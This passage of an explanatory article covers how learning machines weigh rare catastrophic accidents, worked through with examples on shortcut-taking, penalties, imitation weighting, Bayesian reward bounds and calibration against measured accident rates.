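| 1 in 14,000 | about 42,000 | 49% |
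| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 99% |

Optimizing for the worst cases still helps when the data contain too few accidents. Suppose 1,500 recorded shortcuts include one accident instead of the expected three. The average result is +0.33, so a machine that maximizes the average takes the shortcut. The average of the worst 1% of results is −66, so a machine that maximizes that average does the check. Data sets of 1,500 shortcuts would mislead the first machine about 20% of the time. They would mislead the second about 5% of the time, because about 5% of them would contain no accidents for either machine to learn from.

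### Supplying the odds and the cost

If accidents are too rare to appear in the data, somebody has to supply their probability and cost from another source, perhaps incident records or engineering tests. If the probability is 0.002 and the cost is 1,000, the company can subtract their product, 2, from the reward for every shortcut. The machine can then learn to do the check without seeing an accident. The penalty doesn't have to be exact, but if it is less than half the true figure, the shortcut will look worthwhile.

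A correct penalty can still be too weak if the machine is also learning to copy people. In the Waymo system that combined the two, the number λ set how much copying mattered compared with reward. If we apply the same formula to the shortcut task, with the correct average reward of −1 for each shortcut, we get these results:

| Weight on copying people (λ) | Shortcuts taken | Catastrophes per million decisions |
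|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | about 1,150 |
| 0.1 | 8% | about 160 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | about 16 |

The company therefore has to give copying very little weight in this decision, even if it is a good guide to the rest of the job.

How bad the catastrophe would be may also be uncertain. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that samples many possible reward functions, favoring those that explain a set of comparisons between demonstrations well. For Atari games, it can produce 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. A developer can then evaluate a policy under every sampled reward function and find a level of performance that it exceeds under 95% of them. Brown and colleagues use such bounds to rank policies by risk and to help detect policies that exploit mistakes in the inferred reward.

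This could make the machine cautious when people's labels don't determine the cost of the catastrophe. Suppose the sampled costs are spread evenly from 0 to 5,000. The cost is below 4,750 in 95% of the samples, so the lower bound on the shortcut's value is 1 − 0.002 × 4,750 = −8.5, and a machine that relies on this bound does the check.

The bound gives no protection against a mistake that most raters share, and more labels only increase the method's confidence in that mistake. The method also measures uncertainty about what people want, not about how often accidents happen, so the probability of 0.002 still has to come from another source.

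### Overcorrection and calibration

A machine can also give rare events too much weight and avoid risks worth taking. This could happen if the company bases its correction on people who have read the odds. Suppose a safer version of the shortcut has a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 1,000 and is worth +0.5 on average. The weighting function for described losses gives that chance a weight of about 0.0052, ten times the true probability. The machine would then value the shortcut at −4.2 and avoid it, giving up an average gain of 500,000 over a million decisions.

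Optimizing for the worst cases can also make a machine too cautious, even with perfect data. A machine that maximizes its average over the worst 1% of outcomes rejects the shortcut whenever the chance of losing 1,000 is above 1 in 100,000, although the shortcut is worth taking on average for any chance below 1 in 1,000. The extra caution may be sensible if one loss would ruin the company, but not if the company can easily absorb it.

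There is also evidence that people can overcorrect. In *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience*, Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues ran four experiments in which 489 students drew colored balls from virtual boxes before choosing between the boxes. The draws matched the true probabilities exactly. Students who knew the prizes while drawing gave rare events about the right weight, but those who learned the prizes only afterward gave them too much.

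For some students in two of the experiments, the computer played a tone and flashed the ball whenever it was the riskier box's rare outcome. When that outcome was a prize, even students who knew the prizes from the start gave it too much weight. When it was a ball worth nothing, the highlighting didn't affect their choices. An alarm might make people too optimistic about rare gains without making them more careful about rare failures, though nobody in these experiments could lose money.

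An overcautious machine may also be hard to correct from its own experience. If it never takes the shortcut, it collects no evidence that the shortcut is safer than it estimated, much like a person subject to the hot stove effect.

The company can calibrate the machine by comparing the weight it gives the loss with the loss's measured frequency. To find that weight, the company could raise the gain from the shortcut in a test until the machine switches from the check to the shortcut. If the machine maximizes its average result and switches at a gain of g, it gives the loss of 1,000 a weight of g/1,000.

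Suppose the company's records show 20 losses in 10,000 shortcuts. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 820 to 1 in 320, so the machine should switch at a gain between about 1.2 and 3.1. A machine that switches at 0.25 is neglecting the loss, while one that switches only at 13.5 is as cautious as a typical person who has read the odds.

The company should repeat the test at several levels of risk, because one multiplier will not correct them all. The weighting function for described losses multiplies a 1-in-500 chance by nearly 7 but a 1-in-10 chance by only about 1.7.

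Simulated accidents need a similar adjustment if the machine uses them to estimate risk. If 100 of 1,000 simulated shortcuts end in a loss but the true rate is 1 in 500, the company should count each loss about 1/55 as much as each success.

Calibration is much harder for accidents that have never happened. After 10,000 shortcuts without a loss, the company can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 3,300. It may be able to estimate a smaller risk by breaking the accident into steps. For example, if a safety guard fails in 1 job in 1,000, and 1 guard failure in 1,000 injures someone, the risk per job is one in a million. Engineers could measure each step with thousands of observations instead of millions. But the estimate will be too low if people can also be injured in ways nobody thought to include.
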